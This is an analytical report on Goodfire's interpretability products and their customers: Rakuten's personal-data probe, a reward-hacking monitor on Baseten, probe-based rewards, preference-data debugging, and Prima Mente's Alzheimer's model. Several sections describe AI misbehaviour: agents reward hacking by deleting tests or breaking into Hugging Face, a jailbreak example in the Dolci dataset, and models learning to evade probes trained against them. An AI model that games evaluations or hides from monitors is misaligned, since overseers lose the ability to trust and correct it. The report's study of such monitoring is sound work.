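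Goodfire acknowledges that in some contexts companies shouldn't use a probe. Its case for probes applies to companies that want more than one detector. To make a fine-tuned model look for something new, engineers have to retrain it and check that it hasn't become worse at its old task, or else train and run another model. A company that already has a sidecar can add another probe at almost no extra cost.

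The value of this depends on the number of detectors a company needs. DeBERTa models usually have fewer than half a billion parameters, and the computing needed to run a model rises roughly in line with its size, so one pass through an eight-billion-parameter Llama takes about as much computing as 16 DeBERTa detectors. For a company that only wants to find personal data, the sidecar uses more computing than a separate detector. It would still use more than five or six detectors, but the engineering time it saves might make up for that, since each separate model needs its own training, testing and upkeep.

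Goodfire's other argument is that SAE features let engineers check what a detector relies on. This could matter a lot to Rakuten. If the language model that wrote the training messages nearly always introduced phone numbers with "you can reach me on", a probe might learn to react to the phrase instead of the number and then miss numbers that customers paste in on their own. An engineer who saw that the probe leaned heavily on a feature for "offers to get in touch" could notice the problem without reading any real messages. Goodfire says that the features its probe used were very interpretable, but it left those results out of the post. Rakuten got a detector rather than a finding, since the post doesn't describe any fault that somebody found and repaired in this way.

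The deployment meets the criteria for a documented change set out at the start. It is also fairly well attested, since some of the post's twelve authors work at Rakuten. Rakuten's staff presumably ran the test on real messages, or at least controlled it, because Goodfire had no access to the data for training. It is less clear whether Rakuten paid. Goodfire files the case under customer stories and lists the Ember platform as the service it provided, but it also calls the work a research partnership and gives no price.

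Rakuten's decision to filter personal data is harder to attribute to interpretability. The company wanted a filter before it had any detector, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa would have worked about as well, so it would probably have installed some filter anyway. Goodfire's work changed the kind of filter Rakuten used and may have given it a cheap way to add more.

Both accounts describe the launch, so they don't show whether the detector is still running. The end of Ember's API may not have affected Rakuten, which could run Llama, the SAE and the classifier on its own servers. A second detector on the same sidecar would be the best sign that Rakuten found the approach worth keeping, because Goodfire's main argument for the approach depends on using more than one detector.

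The 44 million in the customer story's title is the number of people in Japan who use any of Rakuten's services in a month, but the detector checks only the messages they send to Rakuten's agents.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Goodfire's researchers wrote that they were surprised to see SAE probes beat plain probes. By their summary, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAE features usually give a probe no advantage over raw activations. Smith and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that SAE probes do worse on text unlike their training data, and announced in the title of their post that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported the same weakness in work on detecting deception. Nanda co-authored both the Kantamneni paper and the Google DeepMind post.

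One reason to expect plain probes to do better is that *z* is computed entirely from *x*, so it can't contain information that *x* lacks, and TopK discards some of what *x* has. With unlimited training data and a flexible enough classifier, a plain probe should do at least as well. An SAE can help only by narrowing down in advance which patterns to look for, based on the large amount of unlabelled text it was trained on. This should help most when the labelled examples are few, often mislabelled, or unlike the real data.

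Goodfire's results mostly fit this reasoning. Its SAE probes had their clearest advantage on real messages. They also generally did better when Goodfire corrupted between 1% and 50% of the labels, for instance by marking part of a phone number as an address. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who tested Tilde's product Sieve, had earlier found an advantage for SAEs on a task with little labelled data. But the reasoning doesn't explain why two of the three unfavourable studies found SAE probes weakest on unfamiliar text, where they should have been strongest.

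*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, published in April 2025, a few weeks after the Google DeepMind post, gave more favourable evidence. It found that max-pooled SAE probes do better than probes on raw activations, in agreement with Bricken and colleagues (2024). Max-pooling takes the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in a text, so a single suspicious word can affect how the whole text is classified. The study also improved plain probes a good deal, without any SAE, by giving the model a prompt about the task before reading the activations. This helped most when training data was scarce or the test data was unfamiliar. Those are the conditions in which an SAE should be most useful, so a customer considering paying for one should try a prompt first.

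Goodfire offers four possible explanations for why its result differs from most earlier ones. The jump from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. Its SAE had eight features for each activation, where most earlier work had 32, and a smaller set of features may generalise better from a small training set. Its probe classified individual tokens, while Kantamneni's and Smith's teams classified whole prompts. Much of its data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

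The evidence is best for the last of these. When Goodfire tested the languages separately on data like the training set, SAE probes did better on Japanese and on the mixture, but not on English alone. The Japanese comparison is imperfect because it used a different version of Llama and a slightly different SAE. That SAE had 32 features for each activation, which counts a little against the idea that using eight explained the SAE probes' success, though the test didn't involve real messages.

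If language is the explanation, it would also help reconcile the post with Deng and Bissell's Latent Space podcast, which lists personal data among the tasks where SAE probes can do worse than plain ones. An English-speaking retailer might not get Rakuten's result. But once it has a sidecar running, it can train both kinds of probe and compare them on a few thousand labelled messages. The main thing it would need to add is the SAE.

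### A monitor for agents on Baseten

The Rakuten detector checks what customers write. In October 2026, Goodfire released a monitor that checks what AI agents do, for customers of Baseten. Valued at $13 billion, Baseten runs open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 for other businesses. Baseten also uses Silico itself.

A host like Baseten is well placed to run such a monitor because it already runs the models whose activations the probe reads. Checking every interaction with a second model instead can double the cost if that model is as capable as the one it checks, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind. But activations differ between models, so Goodfire would need to train a separate probe for each model that Baseten's customers want to monitor.

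Press coverage traces the monitor to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), a research post from 17 September. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. Goodfire's example is an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. The post reports a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. The word "know" in the title claims more than this, because a probe can use such a signal whether or not the model knows it is cheating.

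According to press reports, the monitor catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of safe ones. Checking 1,500 sessions costs $51 (about 3 cents each), compared with $233 (about 16 cents each) for the alternative, presumably a language model that reads the transcripts. The saving is useful but much smaller than Rakuten's, and 3 cents seems high for a probe that reuses existing activations. The figure may include a second pass over each transcript, or it may be the price charged to customers rather than the cost of running the probe.

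### What a flag means when cheating is rare

A monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions sounds reliable, but an engineer who receives a flag needs to know something else, which is how likely it is that the flag is right. That depends heavily on how common bad sessions are. If *b* is the share of sessions that are bad, *s* the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches and *f* the share of safe sessions that it flags, then

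share of flags that are right = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and 1 in 1,000 is bad. The monitor catches 94 of the 100 bad sessions. It also flags 8.7% of the 99,900 safe ones, or about 8,690. Only about 1% of the roughly 8,785 flags are correct. An engineer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 700 hours to review them all.

| Bad sessions | Bad sessions caught, per 100,000 sessions | Safe sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
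|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,400 | 7,830 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 8,613 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 8,691 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 8,699 | 0.1% |

If 1 session in 1,000 is bad and the catch rate stays the same, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of safe sessions for half its flags to be right. That is about a ninetieth of the reported figure. A customer can reduce false flags by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then miss more cheating.

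The same false-alarm rate would matter much less to Rakuten, where a false alarm keeps an order number from reaching a chatbot and the customer has to type it again. A false alarm about an agent takes up someone's time or, if the monitor stops sessions automatically, interrupts work that was going well. At the reported rate, a monitor that stops sessions automatically would interrupt 87 of every 1,000 safe sessions.

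The monitor is still useful, because even a poor flag narrows the search. In the example where 1 in 1,000 sessions is bad, only about 1 in 15,000 of the unflagged sessions would be bad. It makes sense to have the probe check every session and a language model judge check only those the probe flags. At the reported prices, checking 100,000 sessions this way would cost about $4,765 ($3,400 for the probe and about $1,365 for the judge), compared with $15,500 for having the judge check them all. If the judge confirmed all the true flags and 1% of the false ones, engineers would receive about 180 flags, roughly half of them correct. OpenAI's own monitoring similarly uses activation probes first and reviewer models after them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

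The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and cheating is far more common in some settings. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a Goodfire experiment in which models solving maths puzzles had access to a forbidden answer file. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. A developer monitoring a training run like that would find most of the flags correct. A company whose finished agent mostly sorts invoices might see one bad session in 10,000, and nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

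False alarms may also fall unevenly across teams. An agent asked to rewrite a team's tests looks much like one that is tampering with them, so that team could get far more than its share of the 8.7%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the same difficulty with cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble common, valuable requests from people defending computer systems. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on its own sessions before looking at the average.

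These figures measure the product and don't show that any named customer has turned the monitor on. Its availability to Baseten's customers doesn't show that either. The evidence needed is a company's statement that it uses the monitor to check its agents, preferably made after a month of reviewing the alerts it raises.

### Other sellers of monitors

Large developers use probes in their own safety systems. Booth reports that Anthropic uses them as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. This supports the claim that probes work in production, but a developer that builds its own isn't a startup's customer.

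Zenity, by contrast, sells security for AI agents to other companies. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside* presents a classifier that uses a language model's internals to recognise malicious requests. It also gives buyers useful questions to ask about any such system, including whether the training data was representative, how the system handles inputs very different from the usual ones, and how often its alerts will wake the person on call. The last question concerns the base-rate problem. A seller's description of its classifier is not in itself evidence that a customer has installed it, so it isn't enough to count Zenity's monitor alongside Rakuten's.

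*When benchmarks lie*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to help explain why a prompt is malicious, which a fine-tuned DeBERTa would not do as easily. The post uses one classifier to detect malicious prompts and another, built on SAE features, to indicate the reason. In its example, somebody uses role-play to ask for help building a bomb. The main classifier flags the prompt, and the SAE features give a person who can't see the text an idea of what is wrong with it. The extra classifier adds almost no overhead.

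This could be valuable to a company that promises not to keep its customers' conversations. Baseten says its service on Microsoft's Foundry platform stores no prompts or responses, so a reviewer could not open a flagged session afterwards unless the customer had kept a copy. A list of active features would at least help the reviewer decide which alarms to pursue. The reviewer would need to interpret the list carefully, because feature labels are rough. A feature labelled "explosives" might also be active on a question about quarrying, and the reviewer could not tell without the prompt.

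## Have customers edited or retrained a model, or changed its data, because of what was found?

Goodfire has edited models, retrained them and cleaned up training data because of what it found inside models. It worked mostly on open-weight models and public datasets, and its published accounts don't name a language-model developer that then made such a change to its own model. The two closest cases are an unnamed user who rescued a failed training run with Silico, and a nonprofit that publicly described faults Goodfire found in its dataset but didn't say it had fixed them.

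### Turning features up and down

An Ember user who wanted shorter answers could look up a feature for "conciseness" and turn it up. The right combination of features and strengths was hard to find in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, so Goodfire added a function named Auto Steer, which picked them based on a short prompt describing the user's aim.

Strong steering turned the model's output into gibberish. Balsam illustrated the cause to The Cognitive Revolution with the days of the week, which language models tend to arrange in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre. No day lies there, so the later layers receive activations unlike any in training. Goodfire now tries to steer along the curve instead. Balsam says this works better, but someone has to map the curve first, which takes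 more effort than picking a feature from a list.

Ember's most practical demonstration was a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. Goodfire turned up a refusal feature only when another feature indicated a jailbreak, because turning it up permanently would make the model refuse harmless requests too. It tested the result on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection of jailbreaks, and reported a drastic gain in robustness with no effect on performance, speed or cost. Goodfire ran this demonstration itself on a Llama model, and didn't say in its launch post whether any of Ember's early partners deployed a model steered in this way.

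Most developers who want a model to behave differently would start by writing a better prompt. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues built on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, prompting steered the models better than every method that worked on their internals. Fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive. SAEs did better in Karvonen and colleagues' 2024 test of Tilde's Sieve. Using SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for text patterns) in code for software tests worked better than the simpler methods tested. Sieve, like Goodfire's jailbreak defence, intervened only when a particular feature was active. Steering probably has the best chance of beating a prompt in cases like these, because a model can fail to follow or misapply a standing instruction, and a user can try to persuade it to ignore one.

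Goodfire has also made narrower edits to models. WeirdChat, Transluce's collection of strange answers, includes a question about whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. Models consistently answer yes. Balsam says a Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer without side effects. In another experiment, Goodfire removed a language model's German while keeping its Dutch.

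These fully count as findings because somebody looked inside the model, located a cause and changed it. Balsam acknowledged their limits, comparing a model to an old codebase that researchers have learned to read but can't yet reorganise. A company whose chatbot has a drink-driving problem could also address it by adding a few hundred correct examples to the training data, without knowing which neuron was at fault.

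### A probe as the source of reward

Retraining makes a more lasting change than steering. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can do it, as with sums or computer code. Checking facts takes far more work, because a long answer can contain dozens of claims and each has to be looked up. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues took the score from probes instead.

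The researchers, all from Goodfire, worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They had it answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The probes then learned to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. If Gemma writes that a certain treaty dates from 1851, training proceeds as follows:

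1. One probe marks the date as a checkable claim, and another estimates the chance that it is false.
2. If that chance is high, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
3. A further probe estimates the chance that the retraction or correction resolves the error.
4. The reward is that estimate multiplied by two ratings, for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma gives.
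5. Training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded responses more likely.

The finished system also uses the probes while it answers users. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes up to 32 possible responses. The system uses the probes to pick the best one and inserts it into the answer, and the model continues from there. Goodfire advertises the result on its website as a 58% cut in hallucinations, achieved "by using interpretability to guide model training". In the paper's breakdown, training accounts for less of the cut than the website suggests.

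| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Retrained model on its own | 10% |
| Original model, with probes running and responses inserted into its answers | About 31% |
| Retrained model, with responses kept separate from its answers | 31% |
| Retrained model, with the best of 32 responses inserted into its answers | 58% |

Of the 58 points, 10 come from the retrained model making fewer errors and 13 from resolving the errors it still makes. The other 35 come from the effect of the inserted responses on the rest of the answer, since the model makes fewer errors after text that acknowledges a mistake. It also makes about 7% fewer claims. A customer who used the new weights without the probes would get only the 10 points, while running the probes on the original Gemma would give about half the full benefit.

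Many errors still remain. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the retrained model's answers, the probes detect about 56. The model corrects about 12 of these, retracts 20 and mishandles the other 24.

The case for using probes rests largely on cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Training the probes also required labels from Gemini, so a company that wanted to train only briefly would save less. A cheaper alternative was to ask Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. When the researchers drew 256 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used each method to choose among them, the probes' choices resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often. As with Rakuten's detector, the activations held information that the model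 couldn't report when asked.

The website's claim of "no degradation in standard benchmarks" is nearly right. Nine of the ten scores moved by a point or less, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. That drop is small but relevant, because the method is meant to make a model more factual.

Neither the paper nor the website names a customer that trained a model this way. The model was Google's, and Prime Intellect, which later used Silico, appears in the acknowledgements only for lending computing power. Goodfire also reports using a materials model's internals as feedback for that model, which is covered with the scientific cases.

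Goodfire's closest example involving somebody else's model comes from robotics. The company says on its website that it worked with an unnamed robotics team and traced unstable behaviour to "brittle internal features". The two-sentence account doesn't mention whether the team changed its model as a result. Balsam told Labenz that Goodfire has several times removed half the parameters of robotics and biology models with no loss of performance, but he didn't say whose models they were or whether anybody uses the smaller versions.

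### Predicting what a dataset will teach

A developer can also change the training data while keeping the training method the same. In June 2026 Goodfire introduced a way to inspect preference data before training on it. Each example in this data has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Developers use preference data late in training to shape a model's manner and judgement, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

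The ideal result of this kind of training has a simple form. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* before training, and *r*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, then afterwards

*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ *β*)

where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to where it started. If two answers are equally likely at first and one has a reward higher by *β*, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the other. The reward is a single number, but it bundles together everything that sets preferred answers apart from rejected ones. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat it as a sum of separate terms for concepts such as politeness, length and refusal. A developer may want to reward some of these and not others.

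The main test case in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* was Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. The paper quotes one prompt that casts the model as a rogue AI in the fictional world of "Cyberia", where no ethics apply, and asks it to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance in discreet packaging. The preferred answer goes along with the request and the rejected answer refuses. One such pair would hardly matter in a dataset this large, so the method looks for groups of similar pairs.

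It starts by running a sparse autoencoder over both answers in every pair and grouping features that tend to be active together. One group might consist of four features for refusing. If three of them are active in the rejected Cyberia answer and none in the preferred one, the pair scores (0 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.75 for refusal. The method also sorts the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer people preferred. It then compares the average score inside each set of pairs with the average outside it:

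Δ = average inside − average outside

If the average for refusal were −0.50 among the fictional jailbreaks and −0.05 elsewhere (invented numbers, like the group of four), Δ would be −0.45, a prediction that training will make the model less inclined to refuse such requests. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred answers are often longer and so activate more features of every kind. A language model labels each group, and a person can open the highest-ranked groups and read the examples.

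As predicted, models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO on Dolci. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was welcome. A model that had refused to describe how a thriller character makes a pistol fully automatic attempted to do so after the training.

Bhalla and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes across many groups of features and obtained an R² of 0.9, meaning that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. This is impressive, but the test favoured a high score because it used prompts from Dolci itself and measured both the prediction and the outcome with the same sparse autoencoder. For behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt, R² fell to 0.58. Such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Goodfire's announcement gives only the higher figure, although the rarer behaviours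 are the ones a developer is most likely to miss.

### From diagnosis to repair

The simplest repair is to delete the offending pairs. Another is reward shaping, which leaves the data alone and subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept:

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

Here *s* is a score for how strongly an answer expresses the concept, read from a feature or a probe, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign rewards a concept the developer wants more of. Bhalla and colleagues tried both repairs. They also tried steering the model during training, and prompting it for the unwanted behaviour during training so that it doesn't learn that behaviour as a general habit.

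Reward shaping did best on safety. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Deleting data can only stop a model from learning something, whereas a larger *λ* can push it in the opposite direction. Balsam told Labenz that filtering and reward shaping are "two sides of the same mountain", with roughly equal effects. That fits the formatting experiments better than the safety ones. The prompting method improved safety so little that the researchers dropped it.

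Formatting was a good test of precision because a text search can count bold type or emoji exactly. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, they usually reduced the others as well. Plain probes tended to respond to formatted text in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the targeted formatting, perhaps because the autoencoder had split bold type into several features and the researchers penalised only some of them. A customer who has one behaviour changed should therefore check whether similar behaviours have changed too.

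The repairs were weakest on the oddest findings. The researchers picked out four behaviours that appeared only with particular prompts:

- flattering users who propose nonsensical physics
- writing a disturbing or bizarre kind of fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question came from
- supplying invented web links on sensitive topics

The best repair reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even that was partial.

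The fan fiction case shows that filtering out known examples may not remove a behavior. One group of prompts asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish nearby. The preferred answers told the story in detail, and the rejected ones declined. Removing these examples once they are known doesn't require interpretability, and the researchers filtered out questionable fan fiction with an ordinary pattern search. DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for an earlier stage of training. They think the model had already learned the habit at that stage, and that related examples left in the preference data strengthened it. A company that deleted only the examples listed in a report on its preference data could easily have the same problem.

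It is less clear that finding such examples requires looking inside a model. Standard safety tests would have exposed the loss of refusals, though only after training and without identifying its source. They would have missed the dying fish, because nobody writes a test for that. But a language model could read every pair, describe how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one, and sort the descriptions into groups. If the pairs average 1,500 tokens and a small model costs $0.25 per million tokens, reading all of Dolci would cost about $100. Goodfire objects that a language model reading the data has to guess what another model will learn from it, while features measure this directly. That is a reasonable argument, but the announcement doesn't test the two approaches side by side. The language model seems likely to find the dying fish examples, but less likely to predict how strongly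 a few hundred examples will affect the model trained on them.

Dolci belongs to Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that used it to train its Olmo 3 models, so Ai2 is best placed to remove the bad examples. In its own account of Goodfire's study, published on 9 September 2026, Ai2 (2026) repeats the story of the fish and confirms that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests. But Ai2 presents the study as showing what outsiders can do with open data and models, and doesn't mention removing or relabelling any examples.

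The finding is well attested, but no resulting change to Dolci has been documented. Ai2 may have corrected the dataset without announcing it, or may be saving the changes for its next model. It may also prefer to leave a published dataset as it is so that other researchers can reproduce earlier results. Ai2 doesn't describe itself as Goodfire's customer, and Goodfire needed no contract to study data that anyone can download. If a future version of Dolci left out the fish and credited Goodfire, the change would be easy to attribute, because Ai2 probably wouldn't have looked for them on its own.

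Goodfire has done similar work on an older Ai2 model, OLMo 2. It used probes to rank the training pairs by their contribution to a harmful behaviour, then deleted the top 30,000 pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected labels, and retrained the model. Here too, the seller changed its own copy of the model. Balsam says that Goodfire has since reproduced the predictive results on models as large as Kimi K3 and GLM. That gives commercial developers one less reason not to try the method, but it isn't evidence that any customer has tried it.

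### Whether training on internals teaches a model to hide

Some AI safety researchers think developers shouldn't train models against internal signals, a practice critics have nicknamed "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model can avoid the penalty either by deceiving less or by representing deception in a form the probe misses, and the developer sees fewer alarms in both cases. The probe also loses its value as an independent check, because the model has been trained against it.

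Goodfire's main safeguard in *Features as Rewards* was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training writes a correction, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores it using the frozen copy's activations. The model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, because they aren't used in scoring. It can still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy, but the ratings for legibility and staying on topic make this harder, since nonsense that scored well on the probe would score badly on both.

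The results support the safeguard in this case. After training, the reward probes identified good corrections equally well on the frozen copy and the retrained model, so retraining had not made the relevant information undetectable to them. The number of false claims that Gemini counted also fell. However, Gemini had supplied the labels for the probes, so an error shared by Gemini and the probes could have gone unnoticed. The researchers audited some of the labels by hand to reduce that risk, and they acknowledge that longer training might change the outcome.

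Another Goodfire experiment gives the critics some support. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model towards refusing while it trained on the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the direction they had used for steering had less effect on the model. They think this happened because the data taught the opposite lesson, so training rewarded changes that counteracted the steering. The experiment shows that training can weaken the effect of an internal direction a developer relies on, although it didn't involve deception or attempts to detect it. Steering on the rejected answers instead, so that the model learned less from them, worked better.

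That fits a principle Tom McGrath set out in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Backpropagation calculates how to adjust each of a model's weights during training. McGrath argues that a model has so many weights that training will get around any barrier to higher reward, so a developer should change what training encourages the model to learn. The principle is sensible, but a developer may not know whether she has changed the incentive or only added a barrier until the model gets around it.

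Goodfire's founders accepted in that interview that the methods are immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models at present. Balsam later told Labenz that models sometimes evade the probe, and that the methods might work with DPO but fail in long reinforcement learning runs. One plausible reason is that DPO uses a fixed set of written answers, while reinforcement learning has the model generate millions of new ones and reinforces those that score well. Balsam also thinks it would be bad to use today's techniques on properties critical to alignment, such as deception. He argues for continuing the work because, in his view, nobody has a credible plan for making AI safe without changing how models are trained.

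*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends work in this area and notes that researchers at several other safety organisations have pursued it too. Its author doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. That argument supports doing the research more than it supports selling a product. Goodfire's evidence is fairly reassuring for a company that wants its chatbot to give fewer false dates, but much too thin for one that wants to train away deception. A customer that only wants to act on a finding about its data can avoid most of the problem by deleting the relevant examples, because the model is then never trained against a probe it could learn to evade.

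### What outside users have done with Silico

Labenz listed several outside projects in his interview with Balsam, after having an AI agent search for examples that users had shared. He described each in a sentence or two. The projects differ in how much they depended on looking inside a model.

The rescued training run is the best candidate for a change made because of a finding. During reinforcement learning, a model had begun to start nearly every answer with the same token. This is a serious fault because the method works by comparing different attempts at a task, and attempts that begin identically tend to stay alike. The user found the cause of the repetition and removed it by editing the model's weights, a change that, unlike steering, stays in the model. The model then gave varied answers again, and the user didn't have to repeat the run.

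Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse and changing the training settings would probably have worked too, but that could waste weeks of expensive computing on a large model, compared with perhaps an afternoon on a small one. Labenz didn't say how large the model was, who the user was, whether the user paid, or whether anyone went on to use the repaired model. The case therefore isn't a documented example of a customer changing a model, though a developer might well pay $1,000 a month for this kind of job.

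Cameron Berg, a researcher who tested Silico before its release, used it to study whether models can detect when someone inserts a concept into their activations. The models apparently couldn't tell whether a concept had been inserted, but could name it when asked what it was. Berg was doing research rather than trying to repair a model.

Baseten worked on compressing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a language model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for every new word. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 13 gigabytes in the usual format, so a company that runs models for thousands of customers at once could save a good deal of money by shrinking it. Although the cache is part of a model's internals, an engineer can test a compression method by checking whether the answers get worse, without learning what any activation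 means. Baseten has discussed some results publicly, but Labenz didn't mention any resulting change to its service.

Prime Intellect is using Silico to automate post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. This sounds like work for a general research agent, which proposes a training run, launches it, reads the scores and tries again. Silico also connects to Tinker, a fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, so an agent could do this work without using a sparse autoencoder. Balsam describes Silico as a fairly general tool for machine-learning research, so a growing list of Silico customers would not show that more companies are acting on what they find inside their models.

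## What followed from the Alzheimer's finding in Prima Mente's model?

Prima Mente, which looks for signs of brain disease in blood, has not publicly reported changing a model, a dataset or a product because of what Goodfire found. In January 2026 the two companies reported, based on evidence from 106 people, that Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, detects Alzheimer's disease largely from the lengths of DNA fragments. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page for prospective partners, calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks).

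### Reading disease from DNA in blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Most of it comes from blood cells, but a little comes from the brain, which doctors can't easily sample in a living patient.

Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to some of the Cs in DNA's four-letter code. This process, methylation, helps control which genes a cell uses. Neurons and immune cells carry the same DNA but different tags, so the tags help show which type of cell a DNA fragment came from. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation.

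Fragments also differ in length. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. Each spool holds about 147 letters of DNA, or 167 with the short linker to the next spool. Enzymes cut most easily between spools, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. A fragment shorter than 147 letters has lost part of the stretch wound around the spool, which may mean the cell had packed its DNA unusually or died in an unusual way.

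Ravi Solanki, a physician, and Hannah Madan co-founded Prima Mente in 2022. The company has its own laboratory. Madan told GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, that brain scans and cognitive scores "don't necessarily tell you how to intervene". *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's alternative, Pleiades, in three sizes, the largest with seven billion parameters. The company trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens, each either a DNA letter or a methyl group. The model first learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then to reconstruct sequences.

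To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente added a classifier and trained it on blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half of them had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Their samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments, which the system processes as follows:

1. Software keeps the fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.
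2. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of activations.
3. The first stage of the classifier combines the fragments from each region into one summary.
4. The second stage combines those summaries into one for the whole patient and predicts whether the patient has the disease.

GEN reports an 89% success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when Prima Mente combined the model with protein markers such as p-tau217. GEN doesn't define success, so these figures are hard to compare with Goodfire's.

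### From nine features to fragment length

According to Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Goodfire's scientists joined Prima Mente's team as it finished training the model. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and wanted to know which were worth testing in the laboratory. It also needed to narrow them down before it could move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

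Goodfire published the fullest account of the method, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, on its website on 28 January 2026. At least six of the fifteen authors, including Solanki, are from Prima Mente, so the model's owner has publicly endorsed the finding.

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. They recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well. The disease classifier might have ignored this information, so Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradient attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's prediction. In its simplest form, the calculation is

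contribution of feature *i* ≈ *f*ᵢ × ∂*y*/∂*f*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's strength, *y* is the classifier's score for Alzheimer's, and ∂*y*/∂*f*ᵢ is how fast the score rises as the feature gets stronger. A feature with a strength of 2 and a slope of 0.3 contributes about 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Both teams had expected methylation to dominate.

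Correlation with fragment length leaves some doubt about what the nine features represent. A longer fragment has more places for methyl groups, for example, so a feature that counts those places would also rise with length. The most direct check would be to remove the features and see how much worse the classifier gets. The customer story lists a similar step, in which Goodfire removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but the research post doesn't report the result.

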